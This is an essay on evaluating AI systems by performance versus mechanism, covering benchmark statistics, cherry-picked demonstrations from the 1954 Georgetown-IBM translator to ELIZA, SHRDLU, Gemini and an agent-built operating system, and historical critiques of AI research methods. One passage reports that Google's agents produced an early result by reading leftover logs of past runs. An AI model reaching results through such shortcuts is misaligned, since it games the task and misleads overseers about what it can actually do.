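# Evaluating AI Systems by Performance and by Mechanism

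## Performance, mechanism and the claims an evaluation supports

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means gathering evidence about what it does and is likely to do, so that someone can decide how to use it. A company may want to know whether a program can handle its customer service. A regulator may want to know whether the same program could help a criminal break into a bank. Broadly, evaluators can give the system tasks and look at the results, or they can study the steps by which it gets from a task to a result. Since the 1960s, critics have complained that AI research relies too heavily on results, and many disputes about what AI systems can do depend on how much results alone can establish.

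*Performance* is what observers see a system do on given tasks. *Ability* is what the system can do across a range of conditions, including untested ones. *Mechanism* is the series of internal steps that turns an input into an output. *Behavioural evidence* comes from inputs and outputs alone, while *internal evidence* comes from inside the system.

### Neural networks and language models

A programmer writes out the steps of a conventional program, so anyone who can read the code can read the mechanism. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which have no such written steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of connected units, or "neurons", that data passes through. In the simplest design, each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The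 result is the neuron's *activation*, which it passes to the next layer. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. After training, the weights normally stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to give answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they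 answer. This reasoning is behavioural evidence because it is also text the model produces.

Internal evidence about a language model consists of a great many weights and activations. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that networks arrive at solutions in the form of billions of weighted connections, and that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand. The companies behind many leading models also keep the weights private, so outside researchers can often study only the models' behaviour.

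### Three claims of different strength

The statement that an AI system "can fix software bugs" could be a claim about a single success, meaning that the system once fixed a particular bug. It could also be a claim about a rate, such as that the system fixes about 60% of bugs of a certain kind. Or it could be a claim about mechanism, that the system works by tracing a fault back to its cause and so will cope with software unlike any it has encountered before. Evidence for one of these claims can provide very little support for another.

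A claim about a single success needs a trustworthy record of what happened and a way to check the result. Sometimes one success is enough. A mathematical proof that passes a computer check is correct, however many failed attempts came before it, and one successful break-in shows that a system can break in under at least some circumstances. But one success doesn't show how often to expect another. Failure to find a flaw is also limited as evidence. The survey *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) warns that it does not show a system is safe to release.

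A claim about a rate requires a sample of tasks, a scoring rule and a statement of which larger set of tasks the sample represents. If the evaluator draws 100 questions at random from a large pool and the system answers 90 correctly, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 0.03. The true rate for the whole pool is probably between 84% and 96%. This calculation assumes a random draw, but test developers usually write or pick the questions themselves.

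*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, the score a system would get across all similar questions. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. One model can therefore clearly outscore another on the fixed questions even when the data are insufficient to tell which is better on questions of that kind.

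Even a well-measured average score doesn't show how consistently a model answers the same question. NIST analysed results from 22 language models and found two tasks on which a set of models scored roughly 83% on average. One task consisted of word problems about small tables of data; in the other, models had to judge whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, a model was fairly consistent when given the same question again, and more of the variation was between questions. On the logic problems, models were less consistent across attempts at the same question, which matters to someone who plans to ask each question only once.

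A claim about how often a model succeeds at a kind of task can also group tasks in the wrong way. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which McCoy and others asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to count the letters in a list. The model was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Most people would call both tasks counting, yet a single accuracy figure for "counting letters" would depend mainly on which lengths the tester included.

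A claim about mechanism needs evidence that distinguishes between the mechanisms that could have produced the same results. Asking more questions of the same sort doesn't provide it. An evaluator can change the task in a controlled way and see whether the answers change as they would under a proposed mechanism, or can examine the system's internals. This matters because people mostly use systems in conditions that no test reproduced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which AI systems often do impressively in tests before release and less well in real use. A rate measured in a test predicts the rate in real use only if the two settings are alike in the respects that affect the system, and knowing which respects those are means knowing something about its mechanism.

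### Two ways to add

Addition is a simple example of the difference. There are 100 whole numbers from 0 to 99, so there are 10,000 sums of the form a + b with both numbers in that range. One program stores all 10,000 answers in a table and looks up the one the user asks for. Another adds column by column, as children learn to do at school.

Both programs score 100% on any test drawn from those sums. If an evaluator picks 100 of them at random and a program gets every one right, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least about 97%. That conclusion is sound for both programs, but it applies only to the 10,000 sums.

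Now ask for 347 + 286. The table has no entry for it. The column program adds 7 and 6 to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1; adds 4, 8 and the carried 1 to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1; then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6. The answer is 633. It can go on like this for numbers of any length, as long as it has the memory. The table would need a million entries to cover numbers up to 999, and a hundred times as many again for each further digit. (The column program may well contain a table of its own, for the 100 sums of two single digits. What it adds is a way of using those few stored facts over and over.)

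Mechanism also matters when a system makes mistakes. A third program might add by columns but never carry. It would get 42 + 35 right but give 73 instead of 83 for 47 + 36. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 55 add up to 9 or less and need no carrying, so this program would score 55% on the 10,000 sums, provided it writes out the leftmost column in full. A table with 5,500 of the answers filled in would also score 55%, so a buyer who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

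For numbers up to 999, the two score differently. The forgetful program is now correct only when neither the units nor the tens column needs a carry, which happens in 0.55 × 0.55 of cases, or about 30%. The partial table can answer only the few sums it already holds, well under 1% of the total. Someone who knew the mechanisms could have predicted both figures without running a new test, as well as which sums the forgetful program would get wrong.

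One three-digit sum exposed the table, but only because the tester thought to ask for a sum outside its range. A table with a million entries would pass that test, and in principle a big enough table could pass any finite test. The philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its limit by imagining a table that could hold a conversation. Reading the column program's code shows how it handles every sum, assuming the machine runs the code faithfully. A neural network has no such code to read, and working out whether it adds by columns or by some other method is a research project.

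### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists have long drawn a similar distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced it in the 1960s, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Practical constraints can keep a system from showing what it knows. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. This suggests that they expected it to fall and merely have poor control of their hands. Other failures persist even without the constraint, which suggests that the system lacks the competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, but he never mastered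 its grammar.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. By their account, a system with a general method of adding is competent at addition, even if no human adds that way, but a system that only looks up sums in a giant memorised table is not. They also argue that researchers apply the distinction unevenly to language models, explaining away their successes much more readily than their failures. One of their examples is an experiment by Hu and Frank, who tested whether models were sensitive to English grammar. Models often did worse when asked outright which of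 "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" was the better sentence than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The direct question also required skill at judging sentences, which the experiment was not meant to test.

*Ability* means much the same as competence. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) say it requires success that is reliable, holds across a range of conditions and is not a coincidence. The last requirement is meant to exclude memorised answers and tricks that happen to suit the test. It is also the hardest to check from a score, and it is one reason testers worry about *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

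### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be understood at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents information and the steps it takes. The implementation level concerns how a physical device carries out those steps. A child with a pencil and a shop's cash register may use the same algorithm to add, on very different hardware. The table and the column program give the same answers to the same 10,000 questions but use different algorithms.

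Ku and colleagues apply these levels to language models, which complicates the neat pairing of behaviour with performance and internals with mechanism. Mechanism, in the sense of steps, belongs mostly to the algorithmic level. Weights and activations belong to the implementation level, so a researcher who has recorded every activation still has to infer the steps. Behaviour can also give clues to the algorithm. Psychologists learned a good deal about mental processes from reaction times and patterns of error before they had tools for observing the brain. The computational level yields predictions too. McCoy and colleagues expected GPT-4's counting accuracy to be uneven because it was trained to predict likely text, and the number 30 appears in writing more often than 29.

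### Other kinds of evaluation

Much AI evaluation does not fit exactly into either judging by results or judging by mechanism. Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers into six "paradigms" of evaluation. They chose the papers to represent a variety of approaches, so the share of papers in each paradigm is only a rough guide to the field. A few papers count under more than one paradigm.

| Approach | What the evaluators do | Share of papers |
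|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems by their scores on standard tasks | 57% |
| Exploratory | Design tasks to test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Estimate an underlying trait or capability from a system's responses | 12% |
| Evals | Look for unsafe behaviour, often by trying to provoke it | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seek guarantees or limits on behaviour, as engineers do for critical software | 7.9% |
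| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use the system, often in controlled trials | 3.2% |

All six approaches rely mainly on behaviour, partly because Burden and colleagues define evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society. They deliberately leave out research that tries to understand a system's inner workings. Yet the six approaches support quite different claims. A benchmark score supports a claim about a rate. Exploratory and construct-oriented studies use behaviour to infer what underlies it. A trial of real-world impact can show that doctors make better decisions with a system's help, but it provides almost no evidence about what the system could do alone.

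## How a demonstration on chosen examples persuades

A demonstration shows a system succeeding on one or a few cases, usually ones its builders picked. Researchers have presented AI to the public this way since the 1950s, and companies still do it at product launches. The procedure varies little. The builders choose a task that an audience will understand and find impressive. They prepare the system for it, which may mean correcting a small error or writing rules for that task alone. They try it, fix whatever goes wrong and try again. Then they show a run that works, live or on film, and the audience concludes that the system can do tasks of that kind.

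If the record is honest, the demonstration proves that the system succeeded once, after that preparation. Viewers draw any wider conclusion themselves. To get from "it translated this sentence" to "it can translate Russian", they have to assume that the sentence was ordinary, that the builders did nothing special for it, and that the machine's method would also work on the next one. These assumptions are fairly safe when the translator is a person. Someone who translates a hard Russian sentence on the spot almost certainly knows Russian, because people have few other ways to do it, but a machine may have many.

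### What selection can hide

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05 and n = 60, this is about 95%. Builders who film 60 attempts will therefore almost always have a success to show, even though the system fails nineteen times out of twenty.

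| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer wonders whether a system's success rate is 5% or 90%. If the builders announce a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, that result is 18 times as likely at the higher rate, which is strong evidence for it. If they make 60 attempts in private and show the best one, they are nearly certain to have a success to show at either rate, and the ratio falls to about 1.05. The film may look the same in both cases, so the viewer needs to know how many attempts were made, which usually only the builders know.

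A live demonstration limits how far a program's builders can pick the best of repeated attempts, but they can still pick the tasks. Many programs always give the same output for the same input. If such a program can correctly translate 5% of the sentences its builders might try, they will find three that work, on average, by testing 60. They can then show those three to an audience, and the program will translate them correctly every time.

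The formula also leaves out preparation. Builders who adjust a system after each failure raise p for the case they plan to show, perhaps to 1, but may barely change the success rate on other cases. Preparation mattered more than luck in the early demonstrations.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences at IBM's headquarters in New York, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next day. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how the system worked from its builders' accounts.

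The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents, along with numerical codes that determined which one the program printed and the order of the English words. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could become "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the next item for one of two other codes. The ending *-a* carried the code for the second equivalent, so the program chose "angle". Another code on the ending made the program put "of" in front of the noun, which gave "of angle".

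The machine put its translations together from parts, rather than retrieving whole sentences from memory as some rival researchers suspected, but those parts closely fitted the sample. Most of the sixty-odd sentences concerned chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter". The linguist Paul Garvin, who wrote the rules, stored verb phrases like "is determined" whole, so the program never had to work out a verb's form. Russian has no articles, so any translator into English has to work out where "a" and "the" belong, and Garvin picked sentences that needed few of them. The sample had no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and the rules could reorder only adjacent items.

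Hutchins judges that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences with a larger dictionary, as long as they followed the same patterns, so it had some narrow ability. But the sentences on other subjects depended on entries and codes that Garvin had written specifically for the demonstration. Journalists preferred these sentences, which were more fun to read than the ones about saltpeter and gave a much stronger impression of range.

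The builders didn't conceal how small the system was, and newspapers reported its 250 words and six rules. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. The comparison implied that something much bigger would follow from the same approach. Dostert forecast that machines would be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three, and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Few reporters passed on IBM's warning about the difficulty. Hutchins notes in a longer account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, that IBM warned in its press release that even this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight.

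Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, but its researchers abandoned the coding from the 1954 demonstration after examining it for a few months. In 1966, the ALPAC committee reviewed machine translation for its American government funders. One of its main complaints was that the output of current systems needed heavy editing, while the 1954 translations had needed none. Hutchins objects that this comparison was invalid because the earlier system had to translate only a small sample that its designers had chosen. The committee's specialists made much the same mistake as the newspaper readers, who had also treated the sample as evidence of general ability, but this time the mistake weakened the case for funding.

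### ELIZA and SHRDLU

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a way to make success likely without preparing for particular sentences. His program ELIZA conversed by typewriter, and in its best-known form it played a psychotherapist. The paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a "typical conversation" in which someone complains about a boyfriend and a father. Near the end, the person types only the word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend, who had made the person come to the session. The program asked this because it found nothing it could use in the word "Bullies", yet the question may be the most perceptive-sounding remark in the exchange.

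ELIZA normally scanned a sentence for keywords, chose the one with the highest rank and applied a template attached to it. In Weizenbaum's example, "I am very unhappy these days", a template can match "I am" and put "How long have you been" in front of the remaining words, whatever they mean. When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA either printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or brought back a phrase it had saved from earlier in the conversation. It answered "Bullies", which was not a keyword, with a saved phrase about the boyfriend.

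The psychotherapist's role made this work far better than it would have elsewhere. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that the knowledge and insight people credited to their conversational partner were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum had little need to pick out good replies, because nearly any reply would pass in the setting he had chosen.

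The paper's stated purpose was to make the program less impressive by explaining it, so that readers would think "I could have written that", but it had little success. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted to study how people mistake such a program for an intelligent one, and ended up causing that mistake on a large scale. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote a copy of the program from the published description, and the copy spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet.

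For more than half a century nobody could check the famous conversation against the original program, because the code was missing. Jeff Shrager and an archivist found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) got it running on a simulation of the 1960s computer, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated*. When they used the published script and typed in the user's lines from the published conversation, the replies matched except in two places, where this slightly earlier version of the code lacked a feature. The program also crashed when someone typed "you are 999 today".

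This is good evidence that Weizenbaum did not invent ELIZA's side of the conversation, but it doesn't show whether the conversation was typical. The same archive holds many previously unseen conversations, and according to Shrager, Weizenbaum had edited many of them by hand, though that doesn't establish that anyone edited the published one. A careful study of the others might show how far the published one was from the average.

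SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, was a much more sophisticated program. It ran a simulated robot arm in a small world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and it took typed instructions in English. In *SHRDLU the Robot*, an annotated copy of part of the demonstration dialogue, the user tells the program to find a block taller than the one it is holding and put "it" into the box. SHRDLU replies that it takes "it" to mean the taller block, puts down the block in its grip and carries out the order. Later the user asks what "the pyramid" is resting on, and the program correctly picks, from three pyramids in the scene, the one it has just mentioned. The program had to analyse the grammar, keep track of the conversation and consult a record of where the blocks were, since keyword templates could handle little of this dialogue.

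In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said he had worked through the dialogue line by line. He thought the program would probably have answered a new question if it was reasonably close to one in the dialogue, in both form and content. But he never tried to make a program that he could hand to someone else for moving blocks around, and nobody pressed him to. People pressed him for something he could demo instead. The dialogue alone doesn't show, even roughly, how much a new question could differ from the scripted ones and still get an answer.

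Winograd later went further in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), written with Fernando Flores, where he argued that SHRDLU had only appeared to understand language. He also came to think that talking to a computer succeeds because of the human listener's intelligence, which is close to what Weizenbaum had said about ELIZA. I would not group the two programs together, though, because SHRDLU's answers did depend on where the blocks were.

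### Chapman's dishwasher

David Chapman, who did AI research in the 1980s, wrote about SHRDLU in his 2018 essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* on the website Meaningness. He calls SHRDLU's dialogue perhaps the most spectacular AI demonstration ever and finds nothing dishonest in it. He thinks Winograd fooled himself along with the rest of the field, and that the program sustained researchers' confidence in their methods for about fifteen years. Critics inside AI, including John McCarthy and Drew McDermott, had raised related complaints long before Chapman's essay.

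The essay describes AI as a mixture of science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle, each with its own standard of success. Spectacle succeeds if it is dramatic and moves people to act. Chapman doesn't object to this. Researchers are excited about their work and compete for money and attention, and a good show can change minds in minutes, far faster than a technical paper can. But he thinks that because shows are so powerful, being honest about the facts is not enough, and presenters should also avoid implying more certainty or understanding than the research supports.

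His main example is an imaginary 1950s television advertisement for an automatic dishwasher, seen by someone who has never heard of such a thing. The advertisement shows a pile of dirty dishes in the sink, then cuts to the dishes clean and stacked on the counter. The viewer might well picture a two-armed robot standing at the sink, which could presumably also vacuum the floor and make the beds. Every fact in the advertisement is true, and a dishwasher may even get glasses shinier than a person can, but the viewer has guessed the wrong mechanism. Once the viewer learns that the machine is a box that sprays hot water, they no longer think it could make a bed.

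The cut in the film also hides some of the work. Someone has to load the machine, which is easy for a person but would be the hardest part for a robot, and wash the big pots by hand. Chapman suspects that AI demonstrations often leave out the equivalent of loading. A viewer can't discover this by counting successes. Even if the dishwasher cleaned every load perfectly, with no selection of examples, that would not be evidence that it could make beds.

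Chapman applied the same reasoning to the deep learning of 2018, meaning neural networks with many layers, but his argument is now out of date. He wrote that SHRDLU's apparent grasp of language was better than that of Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, and asked whether networks that seemed to be learning to translate Chinese were just an expensive way of storing phrase pairs in a lookup table. Today a single language model can discuss almost any subject, translate between many languages and write working software, which no table of phrase pairs could do. Chapman also doubted that machine learning was on the way to a general household robot. That question is still open, but the dishwasher example is a poor guide to the answer because engineers now use models of the same family to control robots.

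He had said that these doubts rested mainly on guesses about how the systems did their tasks. Guessing at a mechanism misled the sceptic, as it misleads the viewer of the advertisement. His account of the viewer's mistake still holds, because it doesn't depend on how good the machines are.

### Demonstrations as staged events

Sociologists have studied the same gap between what a demonstration shows and what its audience concludes, often using machines unrelated to AI. Harry Collins's *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988) compares two crashes that engineers staged in 1984. In Britain, the electricity authority ran a train at about 100 miles an hour into a flask of the kind that carries spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. In the United States, government agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel that was supposed to resist catching fire, but the plane burned.

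Collins distinguished an experiment, which people run to find something out, from a demonstration, which they put on to show what they believe they already know. Television viewers had little way to tell which they were watching. They saw a flask that seemed safe and a fuel that seemed to have failed, and because they had the least access to the details, they had the fewest reasons to doubt what they saw. Specialists could argue about whether the train crash resembled the accidents that mattered, and some thought the fuel had done better than the flames suggested.

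Wally Smith's *Theatre of Use* (2009) treats demonstrations of information technology as a kind of theatre. The presenter plays a user with an invented job and problem, while a real machine responds. The audience has to judge how much of what it sees comes from the machine and how much from the script. The sociologist Claude Rosental studied demos among AI researchers and in European research programmes. He found that researchers use them to win funding, find partners and keep projects moving, as well as to prove a point.

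The 1954 translation fits Rosental's description well. Hutchins thinks attracting research money was probably more important to Dostert than the scientific result, and the demonstration succeeded in attracting it. Judging the demonstration only as evidence misses why a sensible person would stage it, and why other sensible people have kept staging similar ones.

### A video and an operating system

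In December 2023 Google released a video called *Hands-on with Gemini* to introduce its Gemini models. A person draws a duck, hides things under cups and makes hand gestures, and a voice comments immediately, as if the model were watching and listening. A note with the video said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers. Bloomberg reported the next day that Google's staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed their prompts, rather than talking with it over live video. Google's blog post showed that, for a scene about rock, paper, scissors, the staff had given the model pictures of the three hand positions together, with a hint that it was a game.

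Gemini did recognise the game from the pictures. But the audience thought the model was also choosing the right frames from a stream of video, and people had done that. Within about a year, Google and OpenAI were both offering the public models that could talk about live video, so the film misrepresented Gemini as it was in 2023 but showed fairly accurately what came next. A buyer in 2023 would still have needed to know what the model could do at the time.

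Google gave a far more ambitious demonstration in May 2026. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) announced that a team of AI agents had written an operating system from scratch, and that it could run a version of the video game Doom. The work used 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to the Gemini 3.5 Flash model, and would have cost $916.92 at Google's normal prices. Google said the work came from a single prompt, with no further human guidance or corrections. It also listed missing features, including hardware acceleration and complex multi-threading, and called the result a "barebones functional OS". The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn't just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026) described it as a full operating system and "not a toy demo".

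That same week, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues published *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* on the site AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied existing work. Small operating systems are a common student project, and many are available online. Google had raised the worry about copying itself, but did not report comparing the agents' code with public code.

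They also asked how many attempts had come before the successful run. According to Google's post, the first complete system came suspiciously fast, and the team discovered that the agents had been reading conversations from past runs that nobody had deleted. The team added safeguards and started over. Google doesn't say how many earlier runs there were, or how many new runs it took to get a good one. The number of failed runs also affects the price. If one run in ten works and failed runs cost as much as good ones, a working system costs about $9,200 on average.

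The critics may have been too hard on Google when they called the "single prompt" claim misleading because Google admitted that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. That figure appears in Google's post where the company describes organising the agents into roles such as worker, reviewer and auditor, so it may refer to those standing instructions and not to the request for an operating system. Instructions that work for any project are part of the product, and only those written for this project count as preparation for the demonstration. Nobody outside Google can tell how many lines are of each kind without seeing the text.

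Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for publishing the cost, and they accept that the experiment adds to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They also think single, long, realistic projects are worth evaluating, because a standard test of work on this scale would be impractical. They object to how the experiment was reported, and Google could fix much of this by publishing a few files and the number of attempts.

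Google offered the same arrangement of agents as a preview to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, who could try it on projects that Google had not picked. Those customers could find out whether the instructions suited operating systems and little else, although Google warned that they would probably need to buy extra credits.

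## What critics inside the field asked for, 1969 to 1991

Some of the sharpest critics of demonstrations built computer systems themselves or managed people who did. They disagreed about what they wanted instead.

### Glamour and deceit

In 1969 John Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, where he had supervised the team that invented the transistor. He had also chaired the ALPAC committee, which had recently judged machine translation harshly. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of one of the field's pioneers, quotes the letter. Pierce compared the subject's appeal to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote, adding that the glamour blinded the researchers as much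 as the people who paid them.

Pierce's insults rested on a complaint about method. He wrote that the typical researcher's work had been "an experience, not an experiment." The researcher trusted either personal inspiration or untested rules, and built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons. In Pierce's view, this used up a lot of time and money and left no firm knowledge for the next person.

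Church (2007) points out in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that Pierce objected to accuracy statistics as well as to demos. A recogniser might get 95% of words right under favourable conditions and do far worse when the conditions changed, so the figure was a poor measure of its usefulness. Pierce also distrusted pattern matching, which he called "artful deception", and gave ELIZA as an example.

Pierce argued that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need intelligence and a knowledge of language close to a native speaker's. He concluded that engineers should stop trying to build one until scientists had laid the foundations, though he accepted narrower devices if they made economic sense. The ALPAC report had made a similar distinction, and Church thinks it shows that Pierce wanted scientists to judge science on its merits and applied work to be judged by practical measures such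 as speed, cost and quality.

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and worked on it at Stanford, drafted a reply that November. He dismissed the talk of suckers because Pierce had offered no argument for it. He thought most people in speech recognition were learning something about speech, though he admitted he had not done a survey either. He also found a gap in the argument about native speakers. A computer that takes spoken commands can rule out many wrong guesses by checking which commands make sense at a given moment, without understanding English in general.

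McCarthy put the state of the art in speech recognition at 100 words, recognised in real time with 95% accuracy. He wrote that this was not good enough, but that a computer ten times faster might make it useful for a few limited jobs. He conceded that the results of experiments were often obscure and that the experimenters were often to blame. Computer science was new as an experimental field, and its researchers had not worked out what made a good experiment. For the time being, he urged people working on speech, games, theorem proving and pictures to plan experiments that would teach them more than whether the method worked. He didn't say what else they should try to learn, but he published an answer fifteen years later.

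### UNDERSTAND and G0034

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, described AI as "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He blamed this partly on how researchers named the parts of their programs. A programmer can give a part any name without changing what the program does, but if the main loop is called UNDERSTAND, anyone reading the code is inclined to believe that it understands something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, later explained that they describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

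McDermott thought the person most likely to be fooled was the programmer. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out part of understanding. Many later discussions repeat the passage, including *wishful mnemonics* (2023), which takes it from an article by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell.

He applied the same test to semantic networks, which store knowledge as named points joined by named links. A network might record that happiness is a state of mind by joining HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with a link called IS-A. The essay *Truly Part of You* notes that the HAPPINESS point contains nothing except its name. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the network records only that HAPPINESS IS-A G1073, which looks far less like knowledge. The essay extends the test to all the English names, and once they are replaced, a reader can't tell that the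 network has anything to do with feelings.

Renaming takes almost no effort and removes only the meaning that the reader had been supplying. A program that adds column by column will still give 633 for 347 + 286 if every name in it becomes gibberish, and a patient reader could still work out from the code that it adds. The test removes one bad reason for thinking that a program works, but it cannot show that the program does work, so the researcher still needs good evidence.

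McDermott also mocked the assumption that letting the parts of a program communicate in natural language would solve AI's problems. His third and last main complaint was about what happened after a program was finished, or nearly finished. He described a researcher who builds version I, notices its shortcomings, describes a version II that would fix them, and then behaves as if version II existed. Other researchers avoid the problem because it seems to be taken. Nobody builds version II or studies version I closely enough to find out which of its ideas were any good. Avoiding this requires dull work on an existing program, which brought little recognition in the 1970s and which nobody had pressed Winograd to do for SHRDLU.

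McDermott admitted to these faults himself and expected other fields to have equally bad ones. He gave no figures for how common they were in AI, so the paper is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it did.

### McCarthy asks for mechanisms

McCarthy returned to the subject in 1984 as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In *We Need Better Standards for AI Research* (McCarthy, 1984), he described a "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a paper reports only that a computer has done something no computer had done before. Readers can't tell how the work advances science or helps other researchers. McCarthy thought his colleagues lacked good criteria for judging whether research had made basic progress, not that they were dishonest or worse than other scientists.

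He thought a better result was to describe an intellectual mechanism that nobody had identified before and show that it is necessary or sufficient for some class of problems. His example was alpha-beta search, which game-playing programs use to avoid examining pointless moves.

Suppose a program is choosing between moves A and B, and it scores each resulting position by how good it is for the program. The opponent has three replies to A, leading to scores of 5, 3 and 8. The opponent will choose the reply that leads to 3, so A is worth 3. The program then finds that the first reply to B leads to a score of 1. B can't be worth more than 1, because the opponent could choose that reply. The program can therefore reject B without examining the other replies, and its choice is the same as if it had examined them all.

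The saving grows quickly with search depth. If there are 30 possible moves at each turn, a program looking four turns ahead has 30^4, or 810,000, final positions to score. With alpha-beta, it needs to score only about 1,800, twice the square root, if it happens to examine the best moves first. McCarthy wrote that the number of positions without the method is sometimes the square of the number with it. He noted that people prune their options this way when they play, yet the first chess programmers had not identified the method.

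Alpha-beta is not sufficient for playing chess, since it doesn't specify how to score a position. McCarthy called it "clearly necessary", by which he must have meant necessary in practice, because a program with unlimited time could examine everything. But alpha-beta is not necessary even in practice, since DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017 with a different kind of search, guided by a neural network. McCarthy's claim does hold for programs that would otherwise examine every line of play to a fixed depth. It is also precise enough for someone to find its limits, unlike the claim that a program "plays chess well".

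McCarthy also wanted more from ordinary experimental papers. Many of them, including PhD theses, described a large class of problems and then showed a program solving one. Readers could suspect that the author had tuned the program to that example and didn't know whether it could solve others. McCarthy wanted authors to state how general their programs were, ideally after getting the examples to work, when they would know what they had sacrificed to do so. He also wanted referees to be able to run the program, and other researchers to be able to build their own version from the description. He recommended building one as an exercise for students, who would enjoy looking for a simple problem that the program ought to solve but couldn't.

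He offered to set a challenge for programs that were supposed to understand English. He would give the builders an alphabetical list of the words in a news story and in a set of questions about it. They could prepare their system for that vocabulary as thoroughly as they liked, but they had to describe its limitations before he gave them the story and the questions. The test would measure how many questions the system could answer and how well its builders had understood what it couldn't do.

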